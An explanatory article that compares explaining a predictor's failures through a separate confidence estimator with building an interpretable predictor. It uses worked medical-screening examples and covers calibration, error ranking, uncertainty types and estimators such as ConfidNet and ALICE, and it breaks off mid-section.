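# Explaining a model's failures with a confidence estimator, compared with building an interpretable predictor

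## The two routes and the terms needed to compare them

A predictor is a machine-learning model that takes an input x, such as a medical scan, and returns an answer f(x), such as "tumour" or "no tumour". For images and text, the predictor is nearly always a neural network, which computes its answer using millions or billions of numbers set during training. Inspecting these numbers reveals almost nothing about why the model answered "no tumour" for a particular scan, or whether to believe it. A hospital that relies on such a model can deal with its mistakes in two broad ways.

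A developer can keep the predictor and add a confidence estimator, which is a second model, or an added output of the first, that returns a number g(x) approximating the probability that f(x) is right. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), defines the target. Let L be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong; the estimator should return P(L = 1) for the given input. Estimating L is itself a prediction problem, and the estimator can get it wrong. When g(x) falls below a chosen threshold, the system can abstain, which means withholding its answer, usually to pass the case to a person. Because the estimator is also a model, the developer can ask why it gave a scan a low score, in the hope that the reasons will also explain how the predictor fails.

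The alternative is an interpretable predictor, built so that a person can follow how it reaches each answer. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists decision trees and regression models as the most common kinds. Such a model is its own explanation, while an opaque network needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training.

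Whether the estimator can stand in for the readable predictor depends on what people want when they ask for an explanation.

### Three questions in one request

A doctor looking at the answer "no tumour" who says "explain this" might mean any of the following:

1. Why did the predictor give this answer?
2. Is this answer likely to be wrong?
3. Why is it likely to be wrong?

An explanation of why the predictor gave its answer describes the computation inside f, and it can be true whether or not the answer is correct. Phillips and colleagues therefore distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, since an explanation can accurately describe how a system arrived at a mistake. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) argue in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* that someone who understands a model's behaviour on a case may still be unable to tell whether the model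 is wrong or lacks the knowledge for the task. They recommend giving people uncertainty estimates as a complement to explanations.

Designers of AI products already separate questions about why a model gave an answer from questions about how well it performs. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 practitioners at IBM using a bank of user questions in nine categories. "Why", "why not" and "performance" are separate categories, and a later guide, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), puts the uncertainty of each prediction under performance. There is no separate category for why an answer is likely to be wrong.

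A confidence score estimates only how likely the predictor is to be wrong. If g(x) = 0.6 and the estimator is well calibrated, about four in ten such answers are wrong. The score does not show which parts of the scan influenced the predictor, or whether the trouble is a blurred image, an unfamiliar scanner or a rare disease. *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor* (2021) made this complaint about earlier trust scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that it still holds for language models, since a statement like "I am 90% sure" cannot reveal the sources of the uncertainty, and that most explanation research accounts for the verdict but neglects the uncertainty.

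Users notice when an uncertainty estimate comes without an explanation. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), planners looked at staffing forecasts that displayed uncertainty. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another wondered why absences were predictable on some days and not on others, and nine participants wanted some explanatory information with the forecast. The estimate still had a use without an explanation. One planner said that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to schedule a buffer of extra staff, which is a sensible precaution that doesn't require knowing the cause.

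### Calibration and error ranking

A confidence score can do well on one measure of error prediction and poorly on another. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy, so if a score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Error ranking is how well the score places wrong answers below right ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for random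 ordering and 1 for perfect ordering.

Suppose a predictor gives ten answers, eight right and two wrong, and three estimators score them. Ties count as half in the AUROC.

| Estimator | Scores on the 8 right answers | Scores on the 2 wrong answers | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% on all | 80% on both | Yes | 0.50 |
| Squeezed | 60% on all | 55% on both | No | 1.00 |
| Two-level | 100% on five, 60% on three | 60% on both | Yes | 0.81 |

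The constant estimator is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the two errors. The squeezed estimator finds both, since any threshold between 55% and 60% isolates them, but its percentages are wrong because every answer it scores at 60% is right and every answer it scores at 55% is wrong. The two-level estimator has accurate percentages and narrows the search to five answers. The squeezed estimator's defect is less serious because rescaling can fix it, whereas no rescaling can separate answers that share a score. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that if the scores put the true probabilities of being right in the correct order, some order-preserving rescaling will turn them into those probabilities.

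Some estimators used in practice behave much like the constant estimator. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested probes for a failure in which facts from different times conflict inside a language model. The probes were well calibrated by ECE, which was below 0.02, but their AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, so some ranked cases no better than chance. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) likewise found that the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers.

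*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three signals whose calibration errors, between 0.036 and 0.043, were statistically indistinguishable. But the signal based on agreement in the model's behaviour had more than double the resolution of the model's stated confidence. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups of answers with different scores. The comparison is loose because the pooled figures cover different questions for each signal.

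For catching mistakes, ranking matters most. The harmful failure is the confident error, a wrong answer to which the estimator gives high confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) describes how these errors pass unnoticed into use when image classifiers accept confident answers automatically.

### A screening model

In this invented example, a screening model reads 10,000 scans and gets 1,000 wrong. Its confidence estimator flags 2,000 scans as doubtful, including 700 of the errors.

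| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,300 | 700 | 2,000 | 35% |
| Unflagged | 7,700 | 300 | 8,000 | 3.75% |
| All scans | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |

A flagged answer is about nine times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. If doctors reread every flagged scan and accept the system's answers for the rest, the error rate among the answers left to the system drops from 10% to 3.75%. This takes 2,000 extra readings, 1,300 of them for scans the system had answered correctly. The other 300 errors are confident errors, which the doctors don't review because they aren't flagged.

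The flag is a respectable estimator, with an AUROC of 0.78 when treated as a two-level score. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average of 0.79, over 30 combinations of language model and task, for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers. The same paper illustrates how many valid answers can be lost to imperfect ranking when the target is strict. Cutting an error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding more than half of them, even with a well-calibrated signal.

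### Where uncertainty comes from

Uncertainty about a flagged scan is usually divided into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the data, and more examples do not remove it. A scan too blurred to show a small tumour stays ambiguous however many other blurred scans the model trains on, so the remedy is a more reliable test. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limits in the model or its training data, and more examples or a better model can reduce it. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a breast cancer model whose training data contain few young patients. The remedy in that case is more data from young patients.

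One common formula separates the two by comparing several plausible models, for instance copies of a network with different random starting points. It measures uncertainty as entropy H, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest for an even split:

epistemic = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

The subtracted term is the aleatoric part. Suppose two equally plausible models read two scans. On a blurred scan, both put the chance of a tumour at 50%. On a scan from an unfamiliar machine, one puts it at 100% and the other at 0%. The average, which a doctor would read as the confidence, is 50% in both cases. But by the formula, the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric for the blurred scan and entirely epistemic for the scan from the unfamiliar machine. A doctor who sees only the confidence can't distinguish the two cases, and so can't tell even in these coarse terms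 why the prediction is likely to be wrong.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) found that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are each used for several incompatible quantities. *Position* (2025), on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a case much like the unfamiliar scan, where only two candidate models remain and each is certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if we define it by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if we define it by how many models remain.

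*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case with no aleatoric uncertainty in which no amount of the kind of data met in use reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation obtained by a different mechanism removes it. So an "epistemic" label on a flagged scan doesn't necessarily mean that collecting more scans of the same sort will help. Whether the uncertainty can be reduced depends on what kinds of data the hospital can get.

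### Kinds of reasons, and what makes them true

Several tools give reasons, which a score alone does not. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the model's output. An uncertainty attribution does the same for the model's uncertainty. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) shows one for a wrong lung cancer prediction. The yes-or-no feature "Smoker" accounts for more than half of the uncertainty, and an oncologist took this to mean that the model needed data on how much the man smoked.

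A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, so that people can interpret the simple model instead. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if this shadow had been two millimetres wider, the model would have answered "tumour".

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and actionable if it lets someone make a better decision or repair than they could without it. Neither property guarantees the other, because a faithful explanation may contain thousands of terms, too many for any doctor to use, and a plausible, convenient explanation may be false.

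With two models, we must also specify which one an explanation is faithful to. Suppose the estimator gives low scores to blurred scans because the predictor's answers on them are often wrong. "Blur" is then a faithful explanation of the low score. But we cannot tell from the estimator's workings alone whether blur caused the predictor f to err on a particular scan.

### What the doctor and the developer still lack

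Phillips and colleagues observe that developers and end users want different things from an explanation, and the screening example illustrates this. A flag gives a doctor a useful warning that the answer has roughly a one in three chance of being wrong. It doesn't tell her where on the image to look or whether a sharper scan would resolve the doubt. If the answer was "no tumour", she can't tell whether the predictor failed to detect a shadow or detected it and gave it too little weight. She has even less information about an unflagged scan, because nothing distinguishes the 300 confident errors from the 7,700 correct answers among the unflagged scans.

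The developer works with the whole set. Once biopsies or follow-up visits have shown which answers were wrong, he can list all 1,000 errors, but he can't see from the list what they have in common. They might come mostly from one hospital's scanner, from mislabelled training images, or from a type of tumour that the network confuses with scar tissue, and each cause would need a different fix. Explaining the estimator might give him leads on the 700 errors it flagged. On the other 300, the estimator failed along with the predictor, and explaining its scores would show why those answers looked safe.

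## Deciding what must be explained, and whether a confidence model could explain it

A developer who explains the estimator hopes to learn why the predictor fails without having to understand the predictor itself. The argument for this shortcut has four steps:

1. People mostly need an explanation when a model fails.
2. Failures follow patterns, such as frequent errors on scans from one machine.
3. A second model can learn these patterns from a record of right and wrong answers.
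4. Explaining the second model therefore explains the failures.

The predictor keeps its accuracy because nobody has to simplify it. A more ambitious version is to train a confidence network alongside the predictor, which in theory would improve the confidence network and make the predictor more accurate.

The shortcut appeals most to people who doubt that anyone can explain a large neural network directly. Elton (2020) defended this doubt in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* by pointing to double descent, a pattern in which a network's error on new data falls, rises, then falls again as the network grows. He took this as a sign that networks interpolate smoothly between training examples instead of applying a few general rules, so no short list of rules could match what they compute. He therefore expected the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's programme of building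 interpretable models to fail in general, though he granted that nobody had rigorously shown that interpretable models must be less accurate. The inference from double descent is loose, because the curve describes only error rates, and a network could interpolate between examples and still rely on features that a person can name.

Elton instead proposes a system that outputs a decision and an explanation of it, with a confidence level for each. The system also warns its user when a case lies outside its "applicability domain", the range of cases on which it predicts well. In the simplest version, the developer takes the internal numbers that the network computes for each training case and finds the smallest convex shape that encloses them all. A new case on or outside the boundary triggers an alert. Unlike a score alone, the alert gives a doctor a reason for doubt, though a coarse one. It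 may also go off too often, because a network has hundreds of internal dimensions and an ordinary scan can easily be extreme in one of them.

Bhatt and colleagues object that researchers have mostly treated explanations as a proxy for transparency, meaning the information that people receive about how a model works. They propose uncertainty estimates as another form of transparency. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, goes further, arguing that people who want to know a model's limits need an explanation of why its uncertainty varies from case to case.

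The four-step argument goes further than these papers, none of which proposes replacing an explained predictor with an explained confidence score. Elton's system explains its decisions too, and Bhatt and colleagues call uncertainty complementary to explanation.

### How far the premises hold

Whether people mostly need explanations for failures depends on who they are. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, report on a day-long workshop with 33 participants, including developers, lawyers and policymakers. They suggest that a consistently accurate model may not need an explanation, which supports the premise. A participant from healthcare supported it only in part, saying that clinicians must both know a diagnostic model's failure modes and understand how it works before they can comfortably overrule it.

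Other people want explanations of answers that nobody considers mistakes. The workshop discussed software that screens applications to rent a flat. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change next time, and may want to know which of her personal data the model used, so that she can object. If the estimator gives the rejection 99% confidence, explaining that figure doesn't give her either piece of information. The estimator would also be hard to train, because it needs a record of right and wrong answers, and nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have paid the rent.

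Some failures follow patterns. Language models at one participant's organisation confused Paris Hilton with Hilton Hotels and the City of Paris. An estimator could learn that answers about names like these are unreliable, and a person could understand the pattern immediately.

Other failures have no pattern that would pick them out in advance. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a real estimator with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The screening model in the earlier example is right on 90% of scans, and the hospital accepts its answers on 80% of them, so an ideal estimator would let no errors through. The actual flag lets through 300 among 8,000 accepted answers, a gap of 3.75 percentage points. Rabanser and Papernot show that such a gap is at most the sum of five terms:

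- noise that no predictor could overcome
- a predictor too weak for the task
- poor ranking by the estimator
- chance variation in a finite test set
- practical faults, including imperfect training and distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model meets in use and its training data

Noise limits how well any method can explain a model's failures. A confidence estimator can learn how often answers on blurred scans are wrong, but not which ones, because the scans contain nothing more that would explain the errors.

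Some existing models predict how reliable another model is. Brogan (2025), in *Confidence Networks for Providing Output Assurance on Spectrogram Classifiers*, describes work at Sandia National Laboratories on models that classify spectrograms, which are pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time. A secondary network predicts the confidence of the primary model's output from the primary model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer.

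### The estimator may be opaque too

If the estimator is itself a neural network, like Sandia's confidence networks, a developer who can't interpret the predictor probably can't interpret the estimator either. A post-hoc explanation of the estimator would raise the same doubts about faithfulness as a post-hoc explanation of the predictor.

A natural reply is that the estimator could be simple. Its task may be easier than the predictor's, because it only has to recognise the conditions under which the predictor tends to miss a tumour, not the tumour itself. A decision tree based on whether the scanner is old and whether the patient is under 40 might catch a useful share of the errors, and anyone at the hospital could read it.

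How well this works depends on what information the estimator receives. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) distinguish estimators that receive only the predictor's output, those that also receive the input, and those that also receive a further representation of the case. That representation can come from inside the predictor or from an outside source, such as another model or a human expert. They note that an estimator much less powerful than the predictor may benefit from the predictor's internal representation, because it could not compute that representation itself.

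A small tree over scanner age and patient age is readable, but it misses every failure that depends on the image itself. A small tree over the predictor's activations might catch more of those failures, but a branch like "unit 212 above 0.7" doesn't give a doctor a reason they can understand, however few branches the tree has.

Uncertainty can also be harder to explain than an answer. Cresswell makes this point about conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers, with larger sets for less certain cases. If the set for a scan is "tumour, scar or cyst", an explanation must account for three diagnoses that may contradict one another. An estimator that returns only the probability that an answer is right avoids this difficulty, but it doesn't give the doctor the alternatives.

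A simple estimator therefore answers the objection when failures depend on a few conditions that somebody has recorded in plain terms. If failures depend on fine detail in the image, the developer has to choose between an estimator people can understand and one that finds the errors.

### Learning where errors fall without learning how the predictor decides

Suppose two predictors give the same answer on every scan, but one relies on the outline of a tumour and the other on a texture that usually accompanies the tumour. They are wrong on the same scans, so the probability of a right answer, P(L = 1), is the same for both. A confidence estimator that receives only the scan and the answer therefore has the same target for both, and even a perfect explanation of the estimator could not show whether a predictor relies on the outline or the texture.

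Real networks can differ in a similar way. Elton describes classifiers that detected Alzheimer's disease from brain scans with equivalent accuracy. Maps of the image regions behind their predictions differed between training runs, even when only the random starting point changed. This evidence is only suggestive, because post-hoc methods produced the maps and may have caused some of the variation.

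An estimator that reads the predictor's activations, like Sandia's, gets information about how the predictor works. But it learns which activations accompany errors, and those activations may not cause the errors.

Elton found the same weakness in networks designed to output an explanation with each prediction. Two research groups had built networks that classified lung nodules as cancerous or not. One branch of each network gave the diagnosis, and another scored visual attributes that clinicians use, such as sphericity and texture. Both groups presented the attribute scores as explaining the diagnosis, on the grounds that the branches shared their early layers. Elton objected that neither group had shown that the diagnosis depended on the attributes.

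He proposed a test at the layer where the branches separate. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the activations of the units in that layer, D the diagnosis and Aⱼ one of the attributes. The relatedness of the attribute to the diagnosis is

R(Aⱼ) = Σᵢ MI(Lᵢ, D) × MI(Lᵢ, Aⱼ)

where MI, mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If R is zero, no single unit carries information about both the attribute and the diagnosis. A high value proves less. A unit that tracks the size of a nodule would raise the score for sphericity if large nodules also tend to be less round, even if the diagnosis ignored roundness. Elton himself warns against treating such measures as a record of how information flows through the network.

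He also suggests training a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the attributes alone. If this model is less accurate than the diagnosis branch, the network must be using something besides the attributes. The test can show that an explanation is incomplete, but equal accuracy wouldn't show that the explanation is true.

The best reply to the objection is that many decisions don't require knowing how the predictor works. Elton's group trained models to find the L1 vertebra in the lower back. To locate it, a radiologist finds the last vertebra with ribs attached and takes the next one down. The models were brittle, and Elton suspected they used a cruder rule, such as picking the bright object just above the kidneys.

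Suppose an estimator for such a model gave low scores to patients whose kidneys sit unusually low. The hospital could send those patients' scans to a radiologist without knowing what rule the model used. A developer who wanted to repair the model would have a good lead, since this pattern is what we would expect if the model used the kidneys as a landmark. To confirm that it does, the developer would have to experiment on the predictor, for example by moving the kidneys in an image and checking whether the answer moves too.

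An explanation of the confidence estimator can be enough to decide which cases to send to a person. It also provides hypotheses for repairing the predictor, but someone still has to test them on the predictor.

### Errors the predictor could have avoided

If a pattern is simple enough for an estimator to learn, perhaps the predictor should have learned it. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 flagged scans come from an old scanner, and the predictor gets 130 of them wrong. There are only two possible answers, so reversing all 200 would reduce the errors from 130 to 70. Once the developer knows about the old scanner, keeping the predictor as it is and explaining its low confidence scores makes little sense.

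In most flagged groups, reversing every answer would add errors. Across all 2,000 flagged scans, the error rate is 35%, so reversing every answer would raise the number of errors from 700 to 1,300. A warning is still useful in such a group because changing every answer in the same way wouldn't fix the errors.

Gollakota and colleagues show that a subtler form of the objection, concerning the predictor's probabilities, still holds. Suppose the predictor outputs a probability p of a tumour. If p is accurate, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), so the output already contains an estimate of the predictor's error. For a scan with p = 10%, the estimate is 0.09.

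Now suppose that 30% of the old-scanner scans with this output actually show tumours. Their true expected error is

0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25

A second model that learned to predict an error of 0.25 for these scans would be more accurate than the predictor's own estimate of 0.09. It would also reveal a group of scans for which the predictor's probabilities are wrong. Changing the predicted probability from 10% to 30% would reduce the expected error from 0.25 to 0.21.

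The paper's main theorem generalises this example. If an estimator improves on the predictor's self-estimate, the predictor is not multicalibrated, meaning that it is not calibrated within every subgroup that a chosen class of tests can pick out. The converse also holds, except near a blind spot, which for squared error is p = 50%. The error there is 0.25 whether or not there is a tumour, so a badly miscalibrated predictor can still estimate its own error correctly. In experiments with several types of predictor, the estimator's advantage grew with the predictor's multicalibration error.

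If the system reports a tumour only above 50%, correcting the predicted probability from 10% to 30% leaves the answer at "no tumour", which is still wrong for 30% of these scans. But the predictor's own probability now gives that risk, so the separate estimator adds no information. The correction can also change patients' care, because a hospital that sends every scan above 20% to a specialist would now send these.

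Gollakota and colleagues apply this result to networks with one output for the answer and another for the expected error. When training ends, either the error output is little better than the predictor's own estimate of its error, which they consider ideal, or it has revealed a flaw in the prediction output. They also say the error output could help during training by showing where the predictor is miscalibrated. That supports the hope that a confidence network could raise the predictor's accuracy, but it weakens the plan to explain failures by explaining that network, because less remains in the network to explain as the developer uses its discoveries to improve the predictor.

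The estimator has a lasting advantage when it has information that the predictor lacks. Gollakota and colleagues describe a network that screens X-rays, trained on data from several hospitals. A hospital that uses it may lack the computing power to train such a network, but it has its patients' medical histories and its doctors' observations. An estimator with access to these could find errors that can't be detected from the X-rays alone. The same information could in principle also improve the network's predictions, so the case for a separate estimator is strongest when the hospital can't modify the network or combine its output with the extra data.

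Noise in the data is a weaker argument for using a confidence estimator than it seems. Rabanser and Papernot are right that even the best possible predictor errs on ambiguous cases, and an estimator can mark those cases as doubtful without implying that the predictor was built badly. But a well-calibrated predictor would mark them too, by giving them probabilities near 50%.

This objection changes the estimator's purpose more than the other two do. An explanation of why the estimator outperforms the predictor's own confidence is largely a list of flaws to fix or data to add. That list is valuable to a developer, especially before the repairs. It is a weaker reason for a hospital to leave the flaws in place permanently and explain the warnings to its doctors.

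### Writing down who needs the explanation

The argument succeeds for some needs and fails for others, so it helps to settle the need before choosing a method. Participants at the 2020 workshop complained that technical work on explanation often exposes a model's innards without a clear objective. Cresswell advises developers to involve users and the people a model affects before they build anything, to rank what matters most, and to choose measures of success in advance. For explanations, that advice comes down to a short written procedure:

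1. Name the person who needs the explanation. "Stakeholders" is too vague, because a doctor and a patient need different things.
2. State the moment when the person needs it and how much time there is to use it.
3. Write the decision as a choice between actions, such as accepting an answer or rereading the scan.
4. Write down what information would change that choice. It might be the chance of error, the conditions under which errors occur, or how the predictor reached its answer.
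5. Choose a test of whether the explanation improves the decision, and rank this need against the others.

The fourth step also covers the form of the information. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a system that reports the stage of a patient's breast cancer with a 95% confidence interval. The interval might be so wide that it includes early-stage cancer for many healthy patients, so doctors might always override the system. A narrower range, covering the middle half of the likely values, might be more useful to them.

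For the screening hospital, the completed list might look like this:

| Person and moment | Decision | Information needed | Could a confidence estimator supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, on receiving an answer | Accept it or reread the scan | Chance that the answer is wrong | Yes, without any explanation |
| Doctor, disagreeing with an answer | Overrule the system or seek another opinion | Known failure modes and the basis of this answer | Only the failure modes it has learned |
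| Developer, after follow-up has revealed the errors | Collect data, retrain or reroute some scans | What the errors have in common and what causes them | Leads on the errors it flagged |
| Patient, after the diagnosis | Accept it or ask for another test | How certain the diagnosis is and what it rests on | Only how certain it is |
| Review board, comparing hospitals | Keep, restrict or withdraw the system | Error rates by hospital and patient group | Not by itself; the board needs confirmed outcomes |

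A doctor deciding whether to reread a scan needs a confidence score that is generally lower for the predictor's wrong answers than for its correct ones. The hospital can provide that score without explaining either the predictor or the confidence estimator. But when a doctor disagrees with the predictor, they need to know what its answer is based on. If the hospital considers that need the most important, it will need evidence about the predictor itself, even if it can explain the estimator well.

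## Building a confidence estimator and testing that it finds errors

A developer can get the confidence score that the screening hospital needs from three main sources: the probability the predictor already outputs, a second network trained on the predictor's internal layers, or a model trained on a record of the predictor's right and wrong answers.

### The predictor's top probability

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes usually ends with a softmax, a function that turns its raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The network picks the most probable class, and that class's probability, the top probability, provides a confidence score without extra computation. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and reports that more elaborate scores rarely detected failures better than the top probability.

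The percentages are usually too high. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes an image classifier whose top probability averaged 98.1% on a set of 1,000 images, although it classified only 92.4% of them correctly. A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax. If there are only two possible answers, as in the screening example, this cannot change how the cases rank by confidence, so it corrects the percentages without finding any more errors.

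Top probability also discards most of what the network computes. One image classifier in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* represents each image as 768 numbers. Small changes in 767 of the 768 directions leave the top probability almost unchanged, so an image can be unusual in many ways and still get a high score.

Adding a measure of how far an image lies from familiar examples, the obvious remedy, made error ranking worse in the *ShiftGuard* experiment. A possible reason, according to *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, is that most such distances reflect how clearly the classes separate, which the top probability already captures. That paper's method first removes the main directions of variation, then measures how far the remainder lies from correctly classified images of the predicted class. Combined with top probability, this distance ranked errors at least as well as top probability alone in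 382 of 385 tests on altered or unfamiliar images. The gains were small where top probability already worked well, such as 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUROC for two versions of the same network.

### True class probability

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, train a second network to estimate the true class probability, which is the probability the predictor gave to the correct class. Suppose a predictor gives a scan probabilities of 0.5 for a tumour, 0.4 for a scar and 0.1 for a cyst, and the patient has a scar. The predictor wrongly answers "tumour" with a top probability of 0.5, while the true class probability is 0.4. The two numbers differ only when the predictor is wrong, and then the true class probability is lower. Ranking answers by it instead of by top probability therefore moves errors down without changing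 the scores of right answers.

With K classes, the true class probability comes with two guarantees:

- Above 1/2, the answer is right, because no other class can have a higher probability.
- Below 1/K, the answer is wrong, because the K probabilities average 1/K and some other class must be above that.

When the true class probability is between these limits, the answer can be right or wrong. The scar's was 0.4, which is between 1/3 and 1/2, and the answer was wrong. A scan with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 whose first class is correct also has a true class probability of 0.4, but its answer is right. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Corbière and colleagues found that the true class probabilities of right and wrong answers overlapped very little.

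Nobody knows the true class when a new scan arrives, so the second network, called ConfidNet, has to estimate its probability. The developer builds it in five steps:

1. Train the predictor as usual, then freeze it.
2. For each training example, record the probability that the predictor gives to the true class.
3. Feed the activations of the predictor's second-to-last layer into five new layers that output a number between 0 and 1.
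4. Adjust the new layers to minimise the average squared difference between their output and the recorded probability.
5. Copy the predictor's earlier layers and adjust the copy too. The original stays frozen, so the predictor's answers don't change.

The guarantees hold for the true class probability itself. As a reviewer of the paper pointed out, they do not necessarily hold for ConfidNet's estimate of it. The three-class scan shows why. Suppose the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 are accurate, so that half of all scans like this one show tumours, 40% show scars and 10% show cysts. ConfidNet cannot tell these scans apart, and the estimate with the smallest squared error is the average:

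0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.42

The score is 0.42 for both right and wrong answers, so it can't distinguish them. "Tumour" has a 50% chance of being right, so the score also needs rescaling before a doctor can read it as a probability.

To measure how well ConfidNet finds errors, Corbière and colleagues relied mainly on the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the estimator flags. The screening flag has a precision of 35% and a recall of 70%. AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall, and it is more demanding than AUROC when errors are rare. A follow-up, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, gives averages over five runs:

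| Test images | AUPR, top probability | AUPR, ConfidNet | AUROC, top probability | AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), small network | 47.3% | 59.7% | 0.973 | 0.979 |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 48.4% | 53.7% | 0.912 | 0.921 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 71.3% | 73.6% | 0.859 | 0.872 |

ConfidNet did better on every set, but its AUPR advantage shrank from 12 points on the digits to about 2 on the hardest photographs.

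### When the predictor makes no training errors

A more basic problem is that developers often train networks until they make no errors on their training data, as one reviewer observed in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019). The true class is then the top class for every training example, so the number that ConfidNet must learn is always the top probability. ConfidNet could succeed by copying that probability, which is the score it was supposed to improve on. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) raises the same objection to auxiliary confidence models in general.

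The reviewers suggested training the estimator on held-out data, which the predictor has not seen. Corbière and colleagues tried this with 10% of the data. AUPR rose from 73.6% to 73.8% on CIFAR-100 but fell from 59.7% to 38.2% on the digits.

The difference depends on how many errors the held-out data contain. The CIFAR-100 predictor was right on 96% of its training images but only 66% of the held-out ones, which left plenty of errors to learn from. The digit predictors were right on more than 97% of held-out images too, so 1,000 held-out examples would contain fewer than 30 errors. A larger held-out set would contain more, but it would leave fewer examples for training the predictor.

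A good predictor therefore makes its estimator harder to train. The hospital has an advantage over these experiments because biopsies and follow-up visits keep adding confirmed errors after the predictor goes into use. The hospital's 10,000 scans already include 1,000 errors.

With so many errors, the developer could also train the estimator directly on whether each answer was right. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, this target gave an AUPR of 48.0%, compared with 49.9% for the true class probability. Corbière and colleagues suspect that a graded target helps when errors are scarce because it reflects how wrong the predictor was. One reviewer calculated that the advantage was not statistically significant.

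### Deciding what counts as an error

Some mistakes matter more than others, and a right-or-wrong score treats them alike. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, replace the chance of being right with a more flexible idea, competence. The user chooses a way of measuring error, a tolerance δ and a probability threshold ε. The predictor is competent on a case if

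P(error < δ) > ε

The ALICE estimator multiplies the probability that a case resembles the training data by the total probability of the classes for which the predictor's answer would be close enough. Suppose the predictor answers "scar", the probability that the scan resembles the training data is 0.8, and a separate classifier gives 0.5 for a scar, 0.4 for a cyst and 0.1 for a tumour. If only "scar" counts as right, the score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If the hospital considers it harmless to confuse scars with cysts, the score is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.72. The score leaves out the chance that the predictor succeeds on unfamiliar cases, so it tends to be too low.

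ALICE helped most with poor predictors. On CIFAR-100 with an overtrained network, its average precision was 0.738, compared with 0.659 for top probability. With a well-trained network, the figures were 0.978 and 0.975. The word "interpretable" in the title refers to the score, which people can read as a probability. Rajendran and LeVine write that they estimate competence "without worrying about why or how the model made that decision".

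### Learning from a record of answers

An estimator for a language model can learn from the questions, the answers and the marks, without access to the model's internal layers. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) collected answers from eight open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. A judge model with access to the correct answers marked each response.

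They then trained another language model, Qwen3-8B, to read a question and a response and output "yes" if the response was right and "no" if it was wrong. The confidence score is the probability it assigns to "yes". For each of the eight models, they trained a specific estimator on roughly 10,000 of that model's answers. They also trained one general estimator on the answers from all eight models. They tested the estimators on about 3,500 other questions.

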